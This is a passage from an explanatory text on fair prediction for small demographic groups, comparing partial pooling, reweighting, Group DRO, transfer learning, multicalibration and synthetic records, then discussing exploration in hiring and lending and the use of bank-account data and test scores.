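An analyst does not know the true misfit and so cannot calculate the best weight exactly, but an approximate weight can still work well. With 150 outcomes and a weight of 27%, the blend beats both of the other models whenever the true misfit is between about 0.02 and 0.23. Medical research also supports blending. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), which concerns drug trials with roughly 10 to 30 subgroups, cites simulations in which shrinkage methods had a much lower average squared error than separate estimates for each subgroup.

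### When pulling a group towards the average is a mistake

That advantage is an average over many groups, and partial pooling can be less accurate for an unusual group. For a single weight, it is more accurate than the group's own estimate only if the squared difference between the group's true weight and the average is less than 2τ² + s². In the work-experience example, the limit is a difference of about 0.21. The same problem occurs with success rates. If the true rate in the group of 30 were 25%, partial pooling would estimate 14.5% on average, and its typical error would be 10.8 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the raw rate.

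The pull is therefore an error when the analyst has good reason to expect the group to differ. For example, its members may do a different job, or their grades may come from universities that use another marking scale. More data would eventually overcome the prior, but collecting enough from a rarely selected group may take years.

Some versions vary how strongly they pull a group's estimates toward those of other groups. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of ways to borrow data from outside a clinical trial, describes one that borrows less when results vary more between groups. Another sorts groups into clusters with similar results and pools only within each cluster. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which concerns educational assessments, criticises standard methods for using one number to set how strongly they pull every group and every part of the regression.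 An employer might reasonably pull the weight a group's model gives to a test score strongly toward the weight for other groups, but let the group's average performance differ almost freely.

### Bayesian predictions for very small cells

In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) put people in the same cell only if all their recorded details match. The 45,222 people in the Adult income data form 1,376 cells. Of the non-white people, 37% are in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. Most fitting methods merge small cells into larger groups to avoid learning noise, so they are more likely to replace the patterns of minorities with the larger group's.

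The classifier treats every success rate as equally likely at the start, so K successes among N people give an estimate of (K + 1)/(N + 2). It then tests whether the cell's outcomes are compatible with predicting success for everyone in it, or failure for everyone. Three successes among six people are compatible with both, so the classifier uses evidence from broader groups that contain the cell. Fifty-one successes among 100 people rule out both, so it makes no prediction. It made no prediction for 50% of people in the Adult data, 10% in the COMPAS reoffending data and 11% in a bank's marketing data.

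For everyone else, the classifier was more accurate than a decision tree, a neural network and a multicalibration method in every demographic group that O'Neill and Costello checked. In COMPAS, its accuracy was 78%, compared with 67% to 69% for the other three. However, they fitted the classifier to all the outcomes on which they scored it, and the other models to 80% of them. COMPAS averages fewer than four people per cell, so a method that matches each cell's outcomes would score well even if the cells differed only by chance. The results do not show how accurate the classifier would be for new applicants.

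This starting assumption also suits rare outcomes poorly because it pulls estimates towards 50%. It would raise the estimate for the group with 5 successes among 30 people from 16.7% to 18.8%, further from the overall rate of 10%.

### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies each person's error during training, usually by one over the size of their group, so that the groups count equally. Oversampling repeats the small group's records and has much the same effect. Undersampling discards records from the larger group until the sizes match. All three can help if the pooled model's weights were too close to the larger group's pattern.

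Weighting the two groups equally reduces the larger group's influence on the model and makes the model less stable for everyone. With groups of 5,000 and 150, it lowers the effective sample size from 5,150 to about 580. For a model with 20 input variables, this raises the excess error from 0.4% to 3.4% of the noise variance. Undersampling the larger group to 150 would discard 97% of its records.

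Reweighting can also fail in very flexible models. If a model fits every training record perfectly, the weights have no errors to multiply. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes software for making models more robust, cites research in which undersampling the majority helped the minority in such models but reweighting did not. In the research on online courses, oversampling failed to reduce bias because the model relied too heavily on a small set of repeated examples.

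*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested reweighting on 32 tasks built from five datasets of 1,000 to 45,222 people, including credit and income data. On average, reweighting raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate from 61% to 66% and lowered the other group's from 70% to 65%. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate also rose, from 23% to 27%. A lower cut-off for that group would have had a similar effect, so these figures are not evidence that reweighting made predictions for the group more accurate.

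The gains often disappear when researchers tune the plain model properly. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared plain pooled training with 13 alternatives on seven image datasets of about 10,000 to 200,000 images. On test data, resampling improved accuracy for both groups in two datasets, and separate classifiers did so in one. Only random distortion of the training images helped both groups in all seven, and it has no obvious equivalent for application forms. In most of these datasets, the smaller group made up at least about a quarter of the data, so the comparison is weak evidence about very small groups.

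### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of fixing the groups' weights in advance, an analyst can train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it predicts worst. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the objective:

minimise over f [ maximum over λ of Σ λ_g × L_g(f) ].

L_g(f) is the average error of model f in group g, and the λ's are non-negative weights that add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the largest error, so the model minimises the worst group's error. The usual algorithm, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), repeats three steps:

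1. Measure the current model's error in each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e raised to the power of η times its error, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The number η controls how quickly they change.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted total of the errors.

Group DRO can work well when a pooled model has learned a shortcut that holds only for the majority. In one test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a model misclassified nearly all the minority cases before Group DRO and about half of them afterwards. Its predictions for the majority became less confident and, in some groups, less accurate.

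If the small group's outcomes are inherently harder to predict, its error may stay the largest however the model is fitted. The method then moves all the weight to that group, and the organisation ends up applying a model trained on perhaps 150 people to everybody. Predictions for the larger group get worse, and predictions for the small group are less stable than they would be with pooled data.

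Chance can also make a group look worst. Suppose the true error rate is 20% in every group. A group of 10 people has a 12% chance of showing an error rate of 40% or more, while a group of 1,000 has practically no chance. Group DRO would then fit the model to those 10 people. A flexible model can memorise them, which removes their training error without improving predictions for new people.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), a study of medical scans, had only five training cases for women with one type of lung cancer. It adds a penalty that keeps the group weights close to equal, because nearly all the weight can otherwise go to a single group that is hard to predict. The few training cases may also not resemble later ones. When researchers changed the make-up of the minority group in a test set of bird photographs, one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about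 35%, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). A firm would face the same problem if its few hires from a group differed from the group's other applicants.

In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, Group DRO improved accuracy for both groups in one dataset and lowered it for both in five. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compares Group DRO with plain and reweighted training on online comments. Group DRO removed the differences in calibration between groups, but only by making the model poorly calibrated for all of them. Reweighting ranked comments more fairly but widened the differences in calibration. The rarest groups had between 83 and 146 test comments, so their results are imprecise. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found in four datasets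 that the results of Group DRO and resampling can change with the choice of groups.

### Transfer from a larger group or another institution

Transfer learning fits a model to a large source of data, then uses the small group's outcomes to correct it. In a linear model, the analyst fixes the source weights and estimates only the differences from them, with a penalty that sets most of the differences to zero. If 3 of 20 weights differ and the method finds those three, the excess error with 150 outcomes is closer to 3/150 (2%) than to 20/150 (13%). The larger group keeps its own model, so its predictions don't get worse.

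The correction needs a fair number of outcomes before it helps. *High-dimensional transfer learning with unaligned ordinal responses* (2026) tests this on hospital deaths, with 1,000 or 3,000 patients in the source and 100 to 2,000 in the target group. Over 60 random splits, the plain pooled model gave the best probabilities when the target group had 100 or 200 patients. With 500 or more, the corrected model beat both the pooled model and a model trained on the target group alone.

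*Structured Transfer Learning for Survival Risk Stratification in Data-Sparse Clinical Cohorts* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design for populations such as under-represented ethnic groups, and reports better predictions where data were sparse. The main danger is negative transfer. *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) explains that borrowing from a source that follows an unrelated or opposite pattern can be worse than using the target data alone.

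Data from another institution carry extra risks. A second employer may define good performance differently, and its records also cover only the people it selected. The analyst should keep some of the small group's own outcomes out of training to check whether the outside data helped.

### Multicalibration

A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group on a chosen list, at every level of prediction. The groups may overlap, so the list could include both women and people over 50. The standard procedure takes an existing model and repeatedly corrects it:

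1. Sort the predictions into bins, such as ten equal ranges.
2. For each group and bin, compare the average prediction with the actual success rate, preferably among people the model was not trained on.
3. Where the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, shift those people's predictions by that difference.
4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), the program saves the shifts in a list and applies them, in order, to each new person's prediction.

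These corrections need not make predictions worse for the larger group. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the procedure can only lower the overall squared error, although it makes the model more complex. That guarantee applies to real differences between predictions and outcomes, but a small group also has differences that are due to chance. Suppose a bin contains 40 people from a group, their average prediction is 25%, and 14 of them succeed. The procedure would raise their predictions by 10 percentage points, even though the success rate has a standard error of 7.5 points and the gap could be due to chance.

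*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how much data the guarantee needs. Up to slowly growing factors, the number of outcomes needed rises with log(number of groups)/ε³, where ε is the permitted error. Ordinary calibration needs 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 only triples the logarithm. For a short, fixed list of groups, 1/ε² is enough, but the bound can double with each group added.

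Adding groups has only a mild effect, but a small group's predictions can be badly wrong without much affecting the measured error, which weights each group by its size. If a group is 1% of the population and its predictions are wrong by 20 points, it adds only 0.2 points to the measured error. Keeping the group's own error to 5 points requires an ε of 0.0005. For a group half as large, ε would have to be halved, and the required sample would be eight times as large.

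Simpler methods can do better with limited data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites tests in which ordinary calibration methods, such as isotonic regression, produced better multicalibration than holding back data for a separate correction step. Isotonic regression adjusts all predictions with a single rising curve. On the bank marketing data, O'Neill and Costello's multicalibrated model predicted that all 737 people in one cell would sign up for a deposit account, but only 5 had. They set the model's cut-off at the average sign-up rate in the data, which may explain part of this result.

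### Synthetic records

An analyst can also enlarge a small group with artificial records. A common method, SMOTE, picks a real record, finds a similar one and creates a new record at a random point between them. If a firm has 27 hires from a group and generates 500 more records this way, the new records contain no information about kinds of people the firm never hired, because they all lie between existing ones. They also repeat any chance patterns in the original 27.

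Synthetic records can still change a model by giving the group more influence, much as oversampling does, and the small variations between records make it harder for the model to memorise them exactly. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) used a version of SMOTE to balance a dataset on student dropout by outcome and protected characteristics. Afterwards, accuracy in predicting dropout still differed by about 7 percentage points between men and women.

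Chen and colleagues tested FairSMOTE, which balances groups and outcomes and removes records whose labels it flags as biased. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose from 61% to 69% on average, but its false positive rate also rose, from 23% to 28%. The other group's true positive rate fell from 70% to 67%.

More elaborate generators that learn from everyone's records can fill gaps in the small group's data with the larger group's pattern. This is a form of pooling that the analyst may not notice. Test data must contain only real people's records, and the analyst should set these aside before generating anything. Otherwise the analyst may test the model on near-copies of its training records.

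### Does the better-served group just get worse?

Critics object that many methods close a gap between groups by harming the better-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" when the harm reduces the disparity without helping the worse-served group.

The image results of Tan and colleagues support the objection. On test data, they compared each of 90 combinations of method and dataset with a well-tuned plain model. Both groups gained in 29 combinations and both lost in 39. In 9, the worse-served group gained while the other lost, and in the remaining 13 the gap widened. Many of the changes were smaller than one percentage point.

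Chen and colleagues found a different pattern in tabular data, which are closer to job and loan applications. Across eight methods and 32 tasks, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose significantly in 142 of 256 cases and fell in 11. The other group's rate fell in 130 and rose in 19. They call this a zero-sum trade. When they applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group, the other group kept its rates and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The share of people selected was about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone.

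Levelling down is mainly a risk when one shared model must meet a requirement for equality between groups. Partial pooling, transfer learning and group-specific terms can improve predictions for the small group while leaving the larger group's almost unchanged. An analyst can check for levelling down by comparing each group's error on held-out data under the new method with its error under a well-tuned pooled model. If the gap between the groups shrank only because the larger group's error rose, the new method improved predictions for neither group.

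### Choosing a method

The table gives rough starting points. For a yes-or-no outcome, the first column counts only the rarer result, such as hires. The boundaries of 5 and 50 per detail correspond to excess errors of about 20% and 2% in a separate linear model.

| Recorded outcomes per detail in the model | Groups' patterns nearly the same | Some weights differ | Most weights differ |
|---|---|---|---|
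| Fewer than 5 | Pooled model | Partial pooling with a strong pull | No method is reliable; use fewer details and collect more outcomes |
| 5 to 50 | Pooled model with a group indicator | Partial pooling or transfer | Partial pooling with a weak pull, or a separate model with few details |
| More than 50 | Pooled model with a group indicator | Group-specific terms | Separate models |

The Fortune 500 firm has at most about 27 Black and Hispanic hires, so it falls in the first row for any model with six or more details. An analyst who can estimate the pooled model's misfit can use the break-even size worked out earlier instead of these boundaries. Many of the options use group membership, which the law may restrict.

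Reweighting and worst-group training make most sense when the organisation must use one shared model and has at least several hundred outcomes for the small group. Multicalibration can then correct the predicted chances in groups large enough to measure them.

With only 100 or 200 outcomes, the analyst often cannot tell from the data which column applies. The analyst should first tune a pooled model carefully, then compare it with the alternatives over many random splits of the data. If the differences could be due to chance, moderate partial pooling is the safer choice, because it loses little when the groups are alike and captures part of the difference when they are not.

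## Collect the data that are missing

An organisation can get more outcomes by selecting some applicants it would otherwise reject. It can also gather more information about everyone who applies. A better method of fitting the model cannot supply these missing data. The learning curves described earlier can show whether more outcomes or more information about each applicant is more likely to help.

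### Why mistaken low predictions persist

Suppose a firm has interviewed 1,200 people from a larger group and hired 168 of them (14%). It has also interviewed 50 people from a smaller group and hired 5 (10%). The true rate in the smaller group is 18%, but at that rate, 50 interviews will by chance lead to five or fewer hires about 9% of the time. If applicants within each group look alike on paper, and the firm interviews only those with the highest predicted success, it will never interview anyone else from the smaller group, so its 10% estimate will never change.

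An overestimate, by contrast, corrects itself. If the firm had hired 15 of the first 50, it would have interviewed many more people from the smaller group, and its estimate would have fallen from 30% towards 18%. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and they are most common in small groups, whose estimates vary most.

Real applicants differ from one another, so a few from the smaller group will usually score well enough to be selected, and the correction still happens, but slowly. In a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, a lender keeps retraining its model, and the training data grow but remain skewed towards the kinds of people the lender accepts.

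### A bonus for uncertainty

Exploration means selecting some people partly because their outcomes will teach the model something. Computer scientists study it as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, because a gambler can learn what a machine pays only by playing it. One common solution, the upper-confidence-bound rule, ranks people by predicted success plus a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted success + 1.96 × standard error.

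In the example, the standard error is about 0.04 for the smaller group and 0.01 for the larger one.

- Smaller group: 0.10 + 1.96 × 0.04 = 0.178
- Larger group: 0.14 + 1.96 × 0.01 = 0.160

The firm therefore interviews people from the smaller group, although their predicted success is lower. If the next 50 interviews also lead to 5 hires, the standard error falls to 0.03 and the score to 0.159, and the firm goes back to the larger group. It has lost about two hires, because 50 interviews in the larger group would have produced about seven. But if the smaller group's true rate is 18%, the firm will probably find out, and it will then gain about four hires for every 100 interviews it moves to that group.

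When a model uses many details, the bonus depends on how unusual a person's details are:

bonus = 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)′V⁻¹(x − x̄)].

Here x is the list of the person's details, x̄ is the list of averages, and V measures how much the details vary, summed over everyone in the training data. The bonus is large for people whose details are rare in that data, and it shrinks as the data grows.

### Exploration in one firm's hiring

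Li and colleagues tested this rule on the Fortune 500 firm's records. They trained a conventional algorithm, a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, on the 2,617 applicants the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The exploring algorithm started with the same predictions and added the bonus. The researchers then ran both on 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. Each algorithm selected as many people as the recruiters had interviewed in the same month. After every 100 applications, the researchers added the new outcomes they could observe and refitted the models.

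The table also includes an exploring algorithm without data on race, ethnicity or gender, and a conventional algorithm with quotas that match the applicant pool. The hiring yield is the estimated share of interviewees whom the firm would hire.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
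| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploring, without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | slightly under 27% |
| Conventional, with quotas | 19% | about 10% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The conventional algorithm cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. Both raised the share of women, from 34% under the recruiters to 41% under the conventional algorithm and 38% under the exploring one.

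Most of the gain in yield came from using a predictive model at all. To make 200 hires, roughly the number it made in this period, the firm would need about 2,000 interviews at the recruiters' yield, 740 with the exploring algorithm and 625 with the conventional one. On these estimates, exploration would require about 115 more interviews than the conventional algorithm.

The quota result is harder to interpret. Quotas raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviews by about 14 percentage points. Even if each extra interview had replaced someone the firm would have hired, the yield would have fallen only from 32% to about 18%, so the rest of the fall must have another cause. Li and colleagues attribute this to timing, because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, whether or not that batch contained strong candidates from each group. Error in the estimates may also have contributed.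 A firm that set its quotas over a whole year might see a much smaller fall.

### Three checks on the missing outcomes

The yields are estimates because nobody knows how the firm would have judged people whom an algorithm chose but the recruiters passed over. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

They began with people the firm had interviewed, whose outcomes are known. They ranked these people using a separate model trained to predict the recruiters' choices, then compared the top half of that ranking with the top half of the exploring algorithm's ranking. The firm hired 6% of the people who were only in the recruiter model's top half and 17% of those who were only in the exploring algorithm's top half. The result for the conventional algorithm was similar. This check requires no assumptions about missing outcomes, but it leaves out the 95% of applicants who were not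 interviewed.

To include them, the researchers used inverse-probability weighting, which produced the yields in the table. Everyone the algorithms chose had some estimated chance of being interviewed by the recruiters, so the overlap condition held. The weights could still be large, because the recruiters interviewed so few people.

The last check used the random assignment of applications to strict and lenient screeners to estimate outcomes for borderline applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient screener read their application. Among borderline applicants whom the exploring algorithm scored above the median, the firm hired 8.5%, compared with 6.3% of those below it. For the conventional algorithm, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences are about the size of their standard errors, so this check only weakly supports the claim that following the algorithms would improve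 hiring.

The evidence is clearer about who would gain interviews. Black and Hispanic people made up 4% of the borderline applicants whom the conventional algorithm scored highly and 14% of those it scored poorly. For the exploring algorithm, the shares were 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could explain.

### Limits of the hiring study

The firm never used either algorithm, so the researchers could add an outcome to the training data only if an algorithm chose someone whom the recruiters had also interviewed. They give the example of an algorithm that selects 50 theatre majors when recruiters interviewed only five of them. In real use, the firm would learn the outcomes of all 50. With only five, the estimates for theatre majors stay uncertain, so the algorithm keeps selecting them for longer. The 24.3% share may therefore be higher than the firm would see in practice.

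Learning also produced no measurable benefit within the 16 months. The conventional algorithm's yield seemed to decline to the level of the exploring algorithm's, which held steady, but the estimates were too noisy to distinguish the two. The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved until the firm would hire all of them. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner, because the conventional one rarely selected Black applicants and so had few chances to learn about them. Exploration can thus correct a low estimate, but it does not guarantee a group a share of places. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer of its members.

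The bonus also doesn't specifically target under-represented groups. On average, it was only slightly larger for Black and Hispanic applicants, and a rough calculation shows why. If group membership were the only detail in the model, Black and Hispanic applicants would get a bonus of 0.12 and everyone else 0.01. With 40 other uncorrelated details, the typical bonuses would be 0.27 and 0.24, because almost everybody is unusual in some way. A small average difference can still matter when the firm interviews only one applicant in 18 and many people score near the cut-off. At another firm, though, the same rule might mostly favour applicants with unusual degrees or careers.

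The study measures whether the firm decided to hire an applicant and the applicant accepted, so both algorithms would learn any prejudice among the interviewers. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired and promotion records for 233. People with higher scores from the exploring algorithm tended to be promoted more often, while those the recruiters preferred were less likely to receive top ratings. These samples are small and contain only people who got through the whole process.

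### Accepting some people at random

A lottery among rejected applicants gives an organisation the clearest evidence about them. In the earlier phone-call example, 400 of the 500 people accepted from group B succeeded, but the true success rate among all 1,000 applicants was only 50%. Suppose the firm also accepts 50 of the 500 rejected applicants at random. About 10 of them will succeed, which implies a 20% success rate among the rejected and an overall rate of

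(400 + 0.20 × 500)/1,000 = 50%.

The margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. Private information cannot distort this estimate, because the recruiters had no say in who won the lottery. The firm also knows that each rejected applicant had a 1 in 10 chance of acceptance, so it can estimate the model's accuracy among all applicants by giving each winner a weight of 10.

The upper-confidence-bound rule does not provide such weights. Given the same training data, it always makes the same decision about a particular applicant, so each applicant's chance of selection is either 0 or 1. An organisation that explores this way should still fill a few places by lottery if it wants to check the results.

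The drawback is that about 40 of the 50 lottery winners in the example would fail at the job. For a lender, the cost depends on how far below its usual cut-off it lends. Suppose it earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 11%.

| Applicants in the lottery | Default rate | Average loss per loan | Cost of 400 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 15% | $175 | $70,000 |
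| Far below the cut-off | 40% | $1,300 | $520,000 |

### Cheaper ways to explore

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose limiting how often and how far a decision-maker explores below its usual cut-off. A lender would approve some applicants below the cut-off, but none below a lower floor. It would adjust the floor and the chance of approval as its estimates improved. With the costs above, this would confine the lottery to the first row of the table.

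The lender still has no outcomes for people below the floor, which makes estimation harder. Yang and colleagues proved that the lender's estimates still approach the truth as data accumulate, provided there is a single score whose distribution has one peak. This result depends on assumptions about the shape of the distribution, so a lender should be cautious about using the estimates for people far below the floor. In experiments, bounded exploration led to smaller losses than exploration without a floor.

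They also suggest intermediate trials, such as a small loan before a large one or an internship before a permanent job. A trial costs less but is less reliable, because someone may repay a small loan and default on a large one. In their model, full-scale exploration corrects the data faster, but trials can cost less under some conditions.

Smaller loans reduce the lender's losses but provide less information about defaults on full loans. Suppose the lender offers 400 applicants just below the cut-off a loan of a tenth of the usual size. If 15% of them would default on a full loan, and only three in ten of those people default on the small one, the lender sees about 18 defaults at $400 each, compared with 60 at $4,000 each. But even if it knows the three-in-ten figure exactly, it can estimate the default rate on full loans only as precisely as it could from about 107 full loans. To match the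 precision of 400 full loans, it would need about 1,500 small ones. It would also have to give some people both kinds of loan to learn the three-in-ten figure.

### Checking fairness over many rounds

An organisation that keeps updating its model may also want to know whether its decisions are becoming fairer. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this for decisions that also change the applicants, as when a refusal leaves someone with a shorter credit history. Like Kallus and Zhou, they prove that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results among all applicants. The extreme case is the true positive rate, the proportion of people accepted among those who would succeed. Only accepted people have recorded outcomes, so the rate calculated from those records is always 100% in every group.

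The organisation could instead fill in missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but this introduces a different error. For the difference between two groups' success rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

apparent gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀),

where r is the share of a group that the organisation rejects and e is the average error in predicted success among those rejected. Suppose the groups are equally qualified, and the model understates success among rejected people by 10 percentage points in both. If the organisation rejects 90% of one group and 50% of the other, the first group will appear 4 points less qualified. The model is equally wrong about both groups, but it fills in more of the first group's outcomes.

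Their algorithm tries to keep the apparent gap below half the gap the organisation would tolerate, and to do the same for the estimated error caused by filling in missing outcomes. It also encourages accepting a wider range of people, because that makes the error easier to estimate. In partly artificial environments, it was about as fair and effective as an algorithm with access to every true outcome. The method assumes that decisions depend only on recorded details and group membership, so it does not protect against errors that arise when a recruiter also uses unrecorded information.

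### Who bears the cost of learning

Exploration has downsides for the people selected as well as for organisations. An unsuccessful interview takes a few hours of an applicant's time. Someone who is hired and does not succeed may have left a better job, and a default can damage a borrower's credit record for years. In the lottery just below the cut-off, about 60 of the 400 borrowers would default, while later applicants and the lender would get most of the benefit from what the lender learned.

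The other 340 borrowers would repay loans that the lender would otherwise have refused. The case for exploring is therefore strongest when selecting someone who fails does little harm and wrongly refusing someone does a lot, as with first interviews. The case is weaker for large loans, but a lender could reduce the harm by starting with small amounts or by not reporting a first default to the credit bureaus.

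Some evidence suggests that borrowers with low credit scores can benefit from loans that conventional lenders would refuse. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) studied Upstart, an online lender that supplied the data and employs one of the researchers. They matched low-score applicants who received a loan with similar applicants who did not. The borrowers were 2.8% less likely to default on their credit cards later, at a time when the average delinquency rate was 14%, and more likely to buy a first home. The researchers also compared applicants just above and just below Upstart's limit on debt relative to income, and again found that borrowers' finances improved. But Upstart had chosen these borrowers because its model rated them as good risks, so people selected mainly to reduce uncertainty might do worse.

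When the number of places is fixed, exploration also takes places from other people. In the first example, giving the smaller group 50 extra interviews meant giving 50 fewer to the larger group, whose members had better predictions. An organisation can limit this effect by reserving a small, published share of places for exploration. It can decide how many outcomes it needs from each group by using the rule described earlier for dividing a sampling budget.

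### Bank account data

The other remedy is to collect more information about each applicant. Blattner and Nelson traced much of the accuracy gap in US credit scores to short or damaged credit files. Bank account records could help, because they show income, spending and savings even for people who have rarely borrowed.

FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) tests this on 424,546 US consumers who opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. Default meant falling at least 90 days behind, or a worse event such as bankruptcy, within a year. The researchers built models from credit bureau records, with and without bank account data, and tested them on people left out of the model-building data. In the table, "lower-income" means an income of $51,000 or less, measured by payments into the person's accounts.

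| Model | AUC, lower-income | AUC, higher-income | AUC, Black and Hispanic | AUC, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit records | 0.818 | 0.867 | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| Logistic regression, with bank data | 0.822 | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.874 |
| Boosted trees, credit records | 0.843 | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.885 |
| Boosted trees, with bank data | 0.849 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.886 |

Bank data improved every model slightly but did little to narrow the gaps. In the boosted trees, the income gap fell from 0.041 to 0.037 and the racial gap from 0.014 to 0.012. In logistic regression, the income gap did not change and the racial gap grew by 0.001. Switching from logistic regression to boosted trees narrowed the racial gap much more, from 0.025 to 0.014, whereas Blattner and Nelson found that the same switch made almost no difference.

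These changes are also small compared with the uncertainty. The test set contained roughly 460 defaults among Black and Hispanic consumers and 1,300 among White consumers, so the racial gap has a margin of error of about 0.024. Comparisons between two models on the same people are more precise, but a change of 0.002 in the gap is still weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

The study could not test the people most likely to benefit. The data included only about 3,000 people who had a credit score but no more than two credit accounts, and the researchers considered that sample too small for reliable results. Everyone in the data had obtained credit from some lender, so the data included nobody whom all lenders had refused.

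### Larger gains for younger business owners

Bank data made more difference in a study of small-business loans. *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs* (Hair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) used records from two online lenders and a platform that sends each application to several lenders. Lenders often judge a small business by its owner's personal credit score, which tends to rise with age because it rewards a long repayment history.

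The researchers predicted default at the two lenders, first from the credit score and basic facts about the business, and then with bank account data added. The added data raised the AUC from 0.608 to 0.638 for owners under 35 and from 0.671 to 0.679 for older owners. This narrowed the accuracy gap between the two groups by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041.

They next examined whether lenders that relied on bank data approved more young owners. The platform often sent the same application to lenders that did and lenders that did not, so they could compare decisions about the same business. Relying on bank data raised the chance of approval by 2.4 percentage points more for owners under 40 than for owners over 50. The average approval rate was about 20%.

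One of the two lenders also assigned applications to its loan officers at random. Officers who relied most on bank data approved owners under 35 at a rate about 9 percentage points higher than expected, given their decisions about owners over 50 and other officers' decisions. The loans they approved did not default more often. The size of this effect is uncertain because only 15 officers had enough cases to include.

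A gain for one group with short credit histories may not extend to every disadvantaged group. After adding bank data, Hair and colleagues compared the borrowers whose predicted risk fell most with those whose predicted risk rose most. Owners under 35 were 37% more common among those whose risk fell. Owners from areas with a large Black population were also more common among them, but chance could explain that difference. Women were slightly more common among those whose risk rose.

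*Sharpening the Focus* (FinRegLab, 2025) analysed more than 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders and also found that bank data were especially helpful for new firms and for owners who struggle to get credit.

### Education and work history

Upstart also uses applicants' education and employment history. To measure the effect, Di Maggio and colleagues compared its decisions with those of a more traditional model, which the company had developed with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for regulatory reports. Of the people with credit scores below 640 who received an Upstart loan, the traditional model would have rejected 60%. Upstart also charged low-score borrowers less than the traditional model would have, and its returns on their loans were no worse than on its other loans.

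Some of this improvement came from Upstart's more complex algorithm, but the data helped too. When the researchers added education and employment data to the traditional model, it approved significantly more applicants with low scores.

They also found that, among Upstart's borrowers with credit scores below 700, the score was unrelated to default. But such scores may still predict default among applicants. If a lender approves people with low scores only when their other details are strong, the relationship between score and default will be weaker among its borrowers than among everyone who applies.

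Extra details also add small-sample error. By the earlier formula, adding 15 details to a separate linear model for a group with 150 outcomes is worthwhile only if they reduce the noise by at least about 10%. FinRegLab derived 1,976 measures from bank accounts, but its logistic regressions typically used only 10 to 20 of them. A lender with few outcomes for a group could use everyone's data to choose its measures, then let only one or two of them have a different effect for that group.

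### Test scores in admissions

Colleges can collect more information by asking for test scores, which many made optional. In the master's programme studied by Gaebler and colleagues, past grades alone explained 8% of the variation in applicants' marks. Adding GRE scores raised this to 31%. If predictions and marks follow a normal distribution, grades alone would place only 39% of applicants whose marks would be two standard deviations above average in the top fifth of predictions. Adding GRE scores would increase that share to 63%.

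A test helps most when reviewers cannot easily judge an applicant's university. It can also reveal weak preparation, so predictions for a group can become more accurate without rising on average.

At the very selective colleges studied by Friedman and colleagues, disadvantaged students did not earn better grades than their test scores predicted. They should have if, as critics of admission tests argue, scores reflect advantages such as tutoring and understate what disadvantaged students can achieve. But Rambachan and Roth's result on favouritism implies that if a college favours disadvantaged applicants, the grades of those it admits may understate how well the other disadvantaged applicants would do.

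Making scores optional creates a new kind of missing data, because applicants decide whether to submit a score after seeing it. Suppose a college's admitted students average 1500 on the SAT, and an applicant from a struggling school scores 1400. Reviewers might consider that score outstanding for the school, but the applicant sees it is below the college's average and withholds it. If the reviewers assume that people who withhold scores average 1300, they will underestimate this applicant's score by 100 points.

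The college cannot correct this by studying submitted scores, because applicants who withheld theirs are likely to differ from those who did not. It could recover some of the missing scores by asking enrolled students for them. For rejected applicants, it would need to get scores from the testing organisation or require them from everybody. But if scores are required, any applicants who cannot easily take the test may not apply, and they would then be missing from the data altogether.

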